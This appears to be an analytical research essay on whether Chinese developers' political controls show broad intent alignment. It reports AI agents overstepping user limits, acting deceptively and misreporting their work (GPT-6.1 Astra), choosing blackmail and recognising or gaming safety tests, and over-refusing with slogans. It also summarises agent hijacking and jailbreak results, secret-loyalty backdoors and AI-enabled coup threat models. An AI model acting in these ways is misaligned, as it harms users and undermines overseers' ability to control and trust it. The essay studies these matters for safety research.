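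Hirundo argues that the gap is in the model's weights because its retraining made the three main differences statistically insignificant. In a follow-up comparison, however, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the American contractor than for the neutral client. Hirundo interprets this as the model now responding to the type of organisation rather than the client's country. If part of the effect concerns defence contractors in general, that part may never have had much to do with Beijing.

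Running the same prompts through an American coding model would help explain the gap. If that model also wrote weaker code for the American contractor, political training would be an unlikely cause. If it didn't, the gap would be stronger evidence that something in Alibaba's training had affected the code, though it still wouldn't prove sabotage. Ozerov found that the political lean usually fell when Chinese models worked as coding agents, so testing their answers for political lean in that setting could miss an effect on the code.

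The effect would be stronger evidence against Alibaba's control over its model if it were accidental than if it were deliberate. The company sells Qwen to programmers around the world, so it has a commercial reason to want the code to be secure for all of them.

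## Do the same models refuse harmful requests as dependably?

Hirundo tested for harm that the programmer hadn't requested, but developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud. If DeepSeek and Moonshot can make a model do whatever they intend, and they intend it to be harmless, these refusals should hold about as well as the political controls. DeepSeek's refusals have mostly been much easier to break than its political controls. Results for newer models from Zhipu and Moonshot are more mixed.

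### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards institute NIST and tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4).

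For the political part, CAISI used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to iHLS, a security news site, they did so in both English and Chinese. This ratio doesn't show how often any model repeated the narratives, though the American models evidently repeated some.

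One of CAISI's two security tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

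The other test used jailbreaks. With a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek responded to 95% to 100% of requests about phishing, malware and similar subjects, against 5% to 12% for the American models.

A hijacked agent does what the attacker wants instead of what its user wants, which is closer to a failure of intent alignment than of harmlessness. On Christiano's definition, the agent might still count as aligned if it is trying to serve its user but is mistaken about whose instructions it is reading. Even then, the user is no better off, and hijacking counts against the idea that a company able to control a model's answers about Tiananmen can also make it reliably serve a chosen person.

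CAISI is also part of a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who favours restrictions on Chinese models recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

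Political leaders can therefore affect when CAISI publishes its results, and perhaps which ones it publishes. This gives less reason to doubt the measurements themselves. DeepSeek's weights are public, so others can repeat the jailbreak tests, and CAISI has since published results that reflect fairly well on a Chinese company.

### Later evaluations of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM

In December 2025, CAISI reported on a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that used more questions and a longer list of official talking points. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points on average, roughly the same as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The figure was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

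This score measures agreement with the official talking points, although CAISI describes it as a measure of censorship. A model that refused every question would presumably score near zero. A score of 26% also doesn't mean that 26% of the answers followed the official line, because a model that accepted a quarter of the talking points on every question would score about the same as one that accepted all of them on a quarter of the questions.

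The December scores aren't comparable with the September ones because the question set changed. The Kimi evaluation reported no jailbreak or hijacking results. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 but measured only capability and cost, not official narratives or safeguards.

Just Security's claim that CAISI has found ideological alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" is hard to support. CAISI's published reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no narrative scores. In the December comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as the older R1-0528.

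GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now known as Z.ai), did much better on security than DeepSeek had. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI made 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

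None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 was less cautious when a request had no stated malicious purpose. It never refused on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested.

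Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved similarly on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. Security professionals do the same work legitimately, so helping with it isn't always a failure. The report also doesn't compare refusals between countries, because the evaluators tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities.

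### Both kinds of request in one test

*InfoOps Bench* comes closer to a direct comparison because it gives the same models harmful and politically sensitive requests in the same form. Its researchers collect claims from outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, keep those that would do the most harm if people believed them, and ask models to write social media posts promoting them. A model complies if its post keeps the claim intact or makes it more harmful. The researchers also made the same request with 50 harmless political facts and 50 well-documented claims critical of China.

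| Model | Complied: harmful state-outlet claims | Complied: harmless facts | Complied: China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the clearest case of a model whose political controls are stronger than its safeguards against harm. It was much more likely to help spread a harmful claim from a state outlet than to write a post saying that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests.

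The other Chinese developers don't follow this pattern. Kimi K3 refused both kinds of request about equally often. It also disputed the harmful claims in 74% of its replies and helped spread them less often than any OpenAI or Google model. GLM 5.2 wrote nearly all the China-critical posts, but it promoted more of the harmful claims than any other Chinese model and disputed only 5% of them. So its firm refusals in CAISI's cyber test didn't extend to propaganda. Still, Zhipu hasn't given up political control, since Ozerov's chart apparently puts the later GLM-5.3 sixth among 25 models for pro-China lean.

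Harmful content in the test is probably harder to recognise than political content. A question about Tiananmen is easy to identify, while a false rumour about a foreign government may look like ordinary news. The prompts were also all in English, and several Chinese models are less tightly controlled in English.

Liu and colleagues tried to control for severity by matching 58 political requests with 58 similarly serious non-political harmful ones. The Chinese models refused more than the American ones, and the gap was 18.4 percentage points wider on the political requests. But with only four models from each country, this difference could easily be chance. When the researchers assigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models in all 70 possible ways, about 17 produced a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to −0.9 points.

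The choice of political requests could also have hidden a real difference. The requests asked for help with authoritarian acts in general, such as manipulating an election or censoring the press. Chinese developers have less reason to train a model to refuse these than to refuse requests to criticize their own government.

### Tests in China, and models that notice them

Chinese evaluators have found weak safeguards too. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published safety and security grades for 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), two were rated high risk, nine medium risk and three low risk, and one received the best grade, "controllable". These grades appear to concern the models' safety as coding tools.

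CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers attacked it. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether that was a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. Most of CAICT's results are anonymous, so outsiders can't check them against CAISI's. Still, CAICT is a Chinese state institute with reason to be generous to Chinese companies, and its finding makes CAISI's jailbreak results harder to dismiss as American politics.

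CAICT and CAISI define risk somewhat differently. In a joint test with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning involved "sensitive categories" and called this a new type of content security risk. If those categories included politics, a good Chinese safety grade could partly reflect the political content controls that CAISI counts as a fault.

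Evaluators also have to account for models recognising that they are being tested, as Ozerov noticed. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes how Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu models with fictional scenarios, devised by Anthropic, in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation. In a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recognised them nearly 80% of the time.

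*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, found even higher awareness in Moonshot's latest model. Agarwal read 100 of K3's responses to such scenarios and judged that all of them identified the situation as a test. Fifty-three named Anthropic. DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned a test only 1% of the time, and it used blackmail in 98% of runs of a scenario that gave it the opportunity.

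Recognising a test didn't always make K3 behave well. Running outside Moonshot's service, it recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in 22% to 26%. But if awareness sometimes improves behaviour, the better results of newer Chinese models may make them look safer than they are. This could apply to GLM-5.2's refusals, since a request that openly states a criminal purpose is fairly easy to recognise as a test. Neither study measured whether awareness changes ordinary refusals.

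### Why might political control hold better?

One possible reason is that Chinese rules put less pressure on companies to withstand determined misuse than to control political answers. Regulators check political answers closely, though their standard also covers other harms. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, has said that China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. She said it depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reporting to the government, according to ChinAI. A company could therefore satisfy its regulator even if a well-known jailbreak works on its model.

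DeepSeek sharply tightened its model's political answers in Chinese with R1-0528, but that version still complied with 94% of malicious requests when a jailbreak was used. DeepSeek could clearly retrain the model's behaviour, so it may have put little effort into making it resist jailbreaks.

If incentives are the main cause, a company with commercial reasons to make its models secure should do better. Zhipu has had investors to satisfy since its stock market listing in January 2026, and its GLM-5.2 model did better. But CAISI notes that Zhipu published no safeguard results for the model, which is odd for a company that hoped to attract customers through safety.

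Refusing harmful requests is also harder than refusing political ones. Someone using a jailbreak is trying to make the model fail, whereas political audits mostly use plain questions. It also takes more judgement to decide how dangerous a request is than to recognise its subject. Frank found that Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however mildly he worded them, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the wording became more extreme.

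Political controls often fail too when researchers attack them. Ablove and colleagues eventually got relevant answers to every query that the five chatbots had blocked. Liu and colleagues used an automated search that made up to 64 attempts to get round each political refusal. In their preliminary results, the models that refused most often weren't the hardest to get round. Political controls may look more dependable partly because testers rarely attack them as hard as they attack refusals of harmful requests.

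But difficulty doesn't explain the gap between DeepSeek and the American models. CAISI used jailbreaks on both, and the American models complied with only 8% of requests. The gap must have another cause, such as how much effort or money the companies spent on defences.

Some of the measured gap may also come from comparing Chinese models without filters to American models with them. TechRepublic reports that CAISI tested weights locally instead of using the companies' services, which it can't have done for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 because their weights aren't public. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI explains that it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, while the American models kept the safeguards that ordinary users encounter.

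Agarwal's audit gives a rough idea of how much filters can matter. When he ran Kimi K3's weights on another company's servers, the model refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. Moonshot's own service refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones. The comparison calls for some caution, because the model reasoned before answering on only one of the two systems, and the audit's appendix gives different figures for what appears to be the same test.

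Filters are unlikely to account for the whole gap in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation. If CAISI included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, in the jailbreak tests and ran it without filters, it complied at most 12% of the time, based on the range TechRepublic reported. DeepSeek's models also repeated official narratives when run without a filter, so missing filters can't explain why the political behaviour survived when the refusals of harmful requests did not.

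Which version to test depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights will get roughly what CAISI tested, unless it adds its own safeguards. Someone who wants to know whether DeepSeek can make a safe product should also test the hosted service. CAISI acknowledges that results from the developers' own services might differ, especially on security and safeguards.

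## What does this show about the spread of intent alignment?

DeepSeek may have left its models open to jailbreaks because it put its effort into controlling their political answers instead. If so, a model's harmlessness is weak evidence of how well its developer can make it serve the company's aims, and more companies may have that ability than we would guess from their safeguards.

### The case that the skill is common

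The Chinese state wrote the goals for developers' models, so companies could not simply pick goals that their models already met, and a company that ignored the state's goals risked losing its home market. Just over two years after the Measures took effect, the CAC had registered 611 generative AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS. Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many of the registered products must have been built on someone else's model. A fairly ordinary software company can therefore produce a chatbot that the regulator will accept. However, registration is weak evidence that a company controls its model well, because companies write their own test questions.

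Small research teams have also changed models' politics. Naseh and colleagues used only 30 censored answers to teach a small Alibaba model to censor itself on Taiwan.

Developers can do all of this with published methods. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describe alignment methods as "purpose-agnostic tools" that serve whoever sets the goal. When training uses human ratings of answers, the developer can pick raters who share its politics. Some newer methods rely less on raters. With Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and the developer trains it to prefer the rewritten versions. With OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. In both cases a developer can change the values it trains for by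 editing a document, which takes less technical work than collecting new ratings.

Ball and Hackemann also rate what a developer needs in order to intervene at each stage:

| Where the developer intervenes | Access needed | Computing power | Expertise | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | The whole training process | Very high | High | Fundamental |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Persistent |
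| Instructions and filters around the model | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Superficial |

The inference rests mostly on post-training, which many companies can afford and for which open weights give anyone the necessary access. Ball and Hackemann call the result persistent but add that further training can remove it and jailbreaks can bypass it, as happened with many of the Chinese controls.

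The controls also seem to reduce capability only a little. An early analysis by ChinaTalk found a noticeable trade-off between content control and a chatbot's competence on open-ended questions, but it placed the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, by LatticeFlow AI, reports that Chinese models accounted for 30% to 46% of the text that US companies processed through OpenRouter in 2026, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Low prices explain much of that demand, and Hirundo's findings on insecure code suggest the controls may have drawbacks that customers don't notice. But American companies probably wouldn't have bought so much if political training had made the models much worse at ordinary work.

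A general aversion to harm can't explain the political behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much more willing to promote a harmful claim from a state outlet than to write a post about the killings of 1989. Its developer must have taught it, or at least let it learn, a preference that has little to do with protecting people.

The preference doesn't have to come from a state either. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from xAI's Grok that he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Ball and Hackemann report that the model's tone soon shifted. The change apparently came from its standing instructions, the method in the table that takes the fewest resources. Some of the updates led Grok to praise Hitler and give antisemitic answers, which xAI presumably didn't want. So Grok is evidence that a developer can change a model quickly, but may also get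 changes it didn't ask for.

### Targets that fit on a list

Forbidden political subjects can nearly be listed, but nobody can supply a question bank for the general aim of doing what the developer would want. The state gives Chinese companies a lot of help with the list of forbidden subjects. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC expects companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Those numbers are at least ten times the minimums in the published standard. The state also helps with the answers through *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, which has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

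The regulator also tolerates a lot of unnecessary caution. The standard limits refusals of ordinary questions, but a model can refuse everything on one subject and still pass. R1-0528 answered a question about Donald Trump and Harvard with slogans, which probably did DeepSeek no harm with inspectors. An assistant that has to advance somebody's aims can't rely on refusals and slogans. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studied AI agents acting for a principal in dealings with people who have different interests, and concluded that "blind refusal is not loyalty". A loyal agent has to finish the principal's work while holding back information that the other side could exploit.

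Defenders of the inference can reply that the models no longer seem to be just refusing a list of topics. Most of the recent Chinese models that Ozerov tested rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. Colville, in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, describes Alibaba's models as broadly aligned towards "positive messaging" about China for foreign audiences, which is closer to a general aim than to a set of forbidden topics. Official phrases also appeared in answers about other countries, which presumably weren't among the forbidden topics.

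That is good evidence that political training spreads, but weaker evidence that developers control how it spreads. In the same newsletter, Colville discusses a *Nature* study in which researchers trained models on a very small dangerous dataset, and the models became more likely to give dangerous answers on many unrelated subjects. The study found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If a little narrow training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, R1's praise for Cambodia's government may also be a side effect. A developer who wanted a loyal model would need the training to spread as intended, and the Chinese results don't establish that it does.

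Anthropic's experience also suggests that a list of rules doesn't teach a general aim. In May 2023, it published the first "constitution" for its Claude models, which contained instructions for preventing harmful or unhelpful answers. Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), and this was one reason Anthropic replaced the document in January 2026. A Chinese company training on the regulator's 31 types of risk would probably have the same difficulty with questions outside them.

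### Filters behind the training

Companies still put filters around models they have already trained, which fits the conclusion of Ablove and colleagues that training alone isn't reliable enough. Their conference slides also mention a simpler reason. Services such as WeChat have spent years developing targeted censorship techniques, so the Chinese internet industry knew how to block words before it had chatbots.

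Filters can't explain the behaviour of downloaded weights or the several paragraphs of official prose that some models write. The objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that developers shaped the models, but it does show that the shaping can be less reliable when a filter backs it up. If a model gives a forbidden answer about 1989 one time in fifty and a keyword filter catches most of those answers, the company has a workable product. An agent working for days on someone's behalf has no equally simple backstop, because it may pursue the wrong goal without ever using a suspicious word.

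### Answers and aims

Political controls govern what a model writes when someone raises a political subject. Intent alignment, in the sense that matters for powerful AI, also covers what a system tries to achieve when it plans, uses tools and makes hundreds of decisions between instructions. In the one direct comparison, Ozerov found that the pro-China lean typically fell when Chinese models worked inside coding software, which weakens the case for inferring intent alignment from political controls.

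Perhaps the companies never tried to make the lean persist in agents. China's standard doesn't test models working as agents, and programmers rarely ask a coding agent about Xinjiang. The lean might survive in agents if a developer trained for it. *Loyal Agents* gives this some support. It reports that training an agent only to be more capable did not make it better at protecting its principal, and suggests this is because such training never exposes the model to the relationships that define loyalty, such as whose interests it represents and who may see which information. Loyalty in an agent apparently needs its own training. A company that has trained a model to give the answers it wants about Taiwan hasn't started that training, but the result doesn't suggest that it couldn't.

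OpenAI's models almost never refused Pan and Xu's political questions, and the American models that CAISI tested, including OpenAI's, resisted a common jailbreak more than 90% of the time. By these measures, OpenAI shapes its models' answers well, but it is still having trouble keeping models within users' limits on long tasks. In late September 2026 it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out such tasks without help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools or services when that was unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that in internal tests the model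 behaved more deceptively than the earlier model and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done.

On Christiano's definition, an agent that oversteps a limit because it misjudged how much freedom the user granted may still be trying to do what the user wants. Misreporting its own work is harder to excuse this way, since a user plainly wants to know what the agent did. Britain's AI Security Institute saw a related problem when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have been influenced by knowing that the situation was simulated.

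The comparison with Chinese developers has limits. OpenAI was asking its model to do much harder work than answer questions about history. It was also training for two conflicting goals. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI did get part of what it wanted, because the new model had improved on what the company calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. OpenAI also measured the problem against its own standard, which may be demanding.

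OpenAI had money, staff, a strong commercial motive and skill at shaping answers, but it still did not produce a model that reliably followed its instructions. A smaller company's success in shaping answers about Taiwan is therefore poor evidence that the company could do better.

### Whose wish is it?

The preferences in these models come from the state. A model that gives the approved answers still serves Alibaba, which wants to keep its service open, but the state's involvement affects the evidence in two ways.

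Companies that act under orders tend to do only as much as the inspector requires. Their results may therefore understate what they could achieve, and a founder with strong views of his own might push much harder. But the state wrote the list of risks, set the pass marks and published decades of official prose that a model can learn from. A company with private aims would have to produce all of this itself. For example, a chief executive who wanted a model to favour his business interests in every negotiation would first have to work out what that meant in thousands of cases.

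### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers can clarify how much the Chinese controls should change anyone's mind. Suppose that exactly one of three statements is true of AI developers in general:

- Broad intent alignment: they can make a model try to do what they want, including on long tasks and in new situations.
- Topic-level shaping only: they can train dependable answers on subjects they can list, but can't instil general aims.
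- Neither: they can't do even that, and apparent successes come from filters, absorbed text or luck.

Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.3 that intent alignment is broad, 0.5 that developers can only shape topics, and 0.2 that they can do neither. The observer then learns that several Chinese companies dependably control their models' political answers. The likelihood of this evidence is 0.95 under the first hypothesis, 0.9 under the second and 0.1 under the third. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then dividing by the total of 0.755, gives the new probabilities.

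| Statement | Before | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad intent alignment | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.38 |
| Topic-level shaping only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The evidence lowers the probability of "neither" from one in five to about one in 38. The probability of broad intent alignment rises by eight percentage points, almost entirely because "neither" has become less likely. Its odds against topic-level shaping barely change, from 0.60:1 to 0.63:1. An observer who began with probabilities of 0.1 for broad intent alignment, 0.7 for topic-level shaping and 0.2 for "neither" would end at about 0.13, 0.85 and 0.03. In both cases, the observer's view of which of the two kinds of skill is common comes almost entirely from the starting assumptions.

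More examples of the same kind wouldn't help much. Ten independent pieces of evidence from ten developers would raise the odds only from 0.60:1 to about 1.03:1, and the evidence isn't independent, since the developers use similar methods and face the same regulator.

The calculation also overstates how dependable the control is. Researchers have found that it works fairly well in Chinese chat, less well in English and worse still in coding software. Suppose this patchy result has a likelihood of 0.3 under broad intent alignment, 0.6 under topic-level shaping and 0.1 under neither. With the same starting probabilities as before, the results become 0.22, 0.73 and 0.05, so the evidence counts against broad intent alignment. But if the companies never tried to control English answers or coding agents, the patchy result is just as likely under broad intent alignment as under topic-level shaping.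 Setting both likelihoods to 0.6 gives 0.36, 0.60 and 0.04, almost the same as in the table. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how hard the companies tried, which outsiders mostly can't see.

### American developers shape values too

OpenAI and Anthropic also decide in advance what their models should value, and they publish much of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains principles that the company trains its models to follow, though it says its production models do not yet fully reflect them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the text to construct training data. Training on that data changes the model, and a Chinese company would turn the state's list of risks into political training in roughly the same way.

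Reboot's *AI Alignment is Censorship* defines censorship as the exercise of content control and concludes that all AI alignment is censorship. It has a point about the similarity of the methods and the power of the companies that use them. But its definition covers withholding bomb-making instructions as well as withholding the history of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, so it doesn't help much in deciding what to object to. Ball and Hackemann use a narrower test, which counts alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. Denying the Tiananmen killings is misuse on the first ground, while declining to explain how to build a bomb isn't misuse on either.

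The American companies also differ from the Chinese ones in how much they disclose. Anthropic publishes its aims so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. Readers can see, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4's uneven treatment of protest flyers went against those aims. China's rules are also public, but CEIAS notes that the companies' keyword lists are not. If a Qwen model repeats official phrases in an answer about a third country, outsiders have no document showing whether Alibaba wanted it to.

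The two systems also treat users differently. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's own rules come first, then those of the business building a product, then the user's. Users and businesses can override most of OpenAI's guidelines, whereas Chinese users cannot override Article 4. The model should also avoid "steering users with an agenda". *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a commitment never to use hidden instructions in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

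These promises leave gaps. OpenAI's commitment on hidden instructions covers only its own products. Ball and Hackemann note that the training data and methods behind proprietary models are often secret, so outsiders can't check that a company trained a model only on what it published. LatticeFlow AI found clear political differences among Western models too, with Grok the most libertarian and GPT-5 the most "woke", although LatticeFlow sells a product for measuring such differences.

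The US government has also begun to press companies over their models' politics. According to Ball and Hackemann, the Trump administration wanted companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. The Gold Report's *The Surprising Way China's Censorship Is Shaping American AI* describes a possible rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, that would require companies to disclose any political or ideological bias they have programmed into their products. Requiring disclosure is much milder than requiring certain answers, but the pressure to remove particular instructions is closer to what Chinese companies face.

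The evidence from American developers thus strengthens the claim that value shaping is common, but it is mostly a reason for caution about the claim of broad intent alignment. These developers aim for general judgement and write down what they want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models fall short of those aims.

### Who directs AI, or whether anyone can

If many developers can already make AI serve chosen aims, the most important question is whose aims those are. The research organisation Forethought has worked on the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, discusses this risk in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), and the podcast's host says it may be comparable in importance to misalignment. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. AI systems loyal to a head of state or a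 company's chief executive could do much of those people's work without objecting. Davidson also considers leaders who have exclusive access to powerful AI, and systems that are secretly loyal to someone.

Kwon and colleagues develop the last idea in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They call a loyalty secret if someone has intentionally made a model advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who run, audit or use the model. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the loyalty may be narrow, where the model takes a fixed action only when it receives a certain signal, or broad, where the model judges for itself when and how to help.

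Chinese political controls partly fit the definition. They are at least partly deliberate, and they serve an identifiable actor. The state's requirement is public, but a Malaysian using NurAI or a Japanese customer of Abeja probably didn't know that it had affected the answers. The controls are at the narrow end of the scale, since they mostly affect what the model writes about a limited range of subjects.

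Researchers have deliberately built other narrow loyalties into models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' LessWrong summary of their own paper, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. Given a realistic amount of access, auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. According to the summary, whether current methods can produce broad loyalties is an open question. Topic-level shaping falls short of broad intent alignment in the same way, and the people most worried about misuse don't claim that anyone has got past this limit.

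The opposite reading is that technical alignment should stay the priority. Evidence from China indicates that developers can shape their models' answers, but OpenAI has evidence that its agents still break rules they have been given. Ball and Hackemann warn about censors but oppose stopping alignment research, because they expect failures to do more damage as systems act with more autonomy and less oversight. People could easily overestimate how safe AI is if companies control their chatbots' opinions but not their agents' actions.

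The two concerns are also linked, because a coup plotter needs AI that reliably works for them. If broad intent alignment is hard, loyal AI is hard to get for bad purposes as well as good ones. In reply to a reader on LessWrong, one of Kwon's co-authors said the secret-loyalty scenarios involve people who are "decently good at instilling" a model's goals. Further progress on alignment would make those scenarios more realistic, but it would also reduce the chance of systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, which is the main reason for doing alignment work.

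The weight each concern deserves depends on how AI is used. Shaping chatbots' answers on particular topics is enough to mislead millions of people, so it already matters who directs chatbots, whether or not developers can align AI more broadly. Ball and Hackemann's proposals fit this problem: independent audits, standard tests for political bias and enough competing models that users can switch. For agents that act unsupervised, the Chinese controls give little reason to think the technical problem of alignment is close to solved.

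### Tests that would separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from situations where broad intent alignment and topic-level shaping predict different behaviour. In the worked example, suppose a model passed a test that it would pass 80% of the time under broad intent alignment, 20% under topic-level shaping and 5% under neither. Starting from the probabilities in the table, that result would raise the probability of broad intent alignment from 0.38 to about 0.71, a much larger change than another hundred questions about Tiananmen would produce.

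Testing a model on events that happened after its training is one way to tell whether it is pursuing its developer's aims or has only learned answers on particular subjects. A tester could take an open-weight model, wait for a political event in China, and give the model a factual account that leaves out any official statement. If the model has only learned answers on known subjects, it should describe the event much as it would describe a similar one in Brazil. If it is trying to protect what its developer wants protected, it should treat the Chinese event more carefully, even before the government announces a position. The event should differ from the usual sensitive subjects. A safety scandal that embarrasses a ministry might work, but a new protest in Hong Kong would be too close to questions the developer has already trained the model on. Kimi K2 Thinking gave balanced answers when it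 could search the web, which is an early hint that its training shaped answers on particular topics.

The tester would also have to rule out habits learned from training text, since a model that has read a lot of state media might guess how those outlets would cover a scandal. Giving American models the same account in Chinese would show how much of the caution comes from training text alone.

Agent tasks are more informative when the user and the developer want different things. A user might ask an agent to compile a public archive of deleted posts about a protest, or to choose between Alibaba's cloud service and a cheaper rival. The tester would record what the agent did over many steps, including whether it quietly did the job badly, because an agent can serve its developer without refusing anything. Ozerov measured answers inside coding software, which doesn't cover this. The tester also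 needs to know what the developer intended. OpenAI's published chain of command says which instructions take priority in a conflict, so a tester can check OpenAI's models against it. For a Chinese developer, only the political wishes are on record. If a model ignored Alibaba's commercial interests, it might be disobeying Alibaba, or Alibaba might want it to act that way to keep customers' trust.

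To test for covert preferences, Kwon and colleagues recommend putting a model in situations where a particular actor's interests are at stake, and comparing its behaviour with how it acts in matched cases that involve someone else. A tester might have it review a contract with Alibaba as one party, then the same contract with a similar company in Alibaba's place. Hirundo's experiment with clients' names was a test of this sort, but it covered only one coding task. A difference between the cases wouldn't prove that anyone intended it. In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

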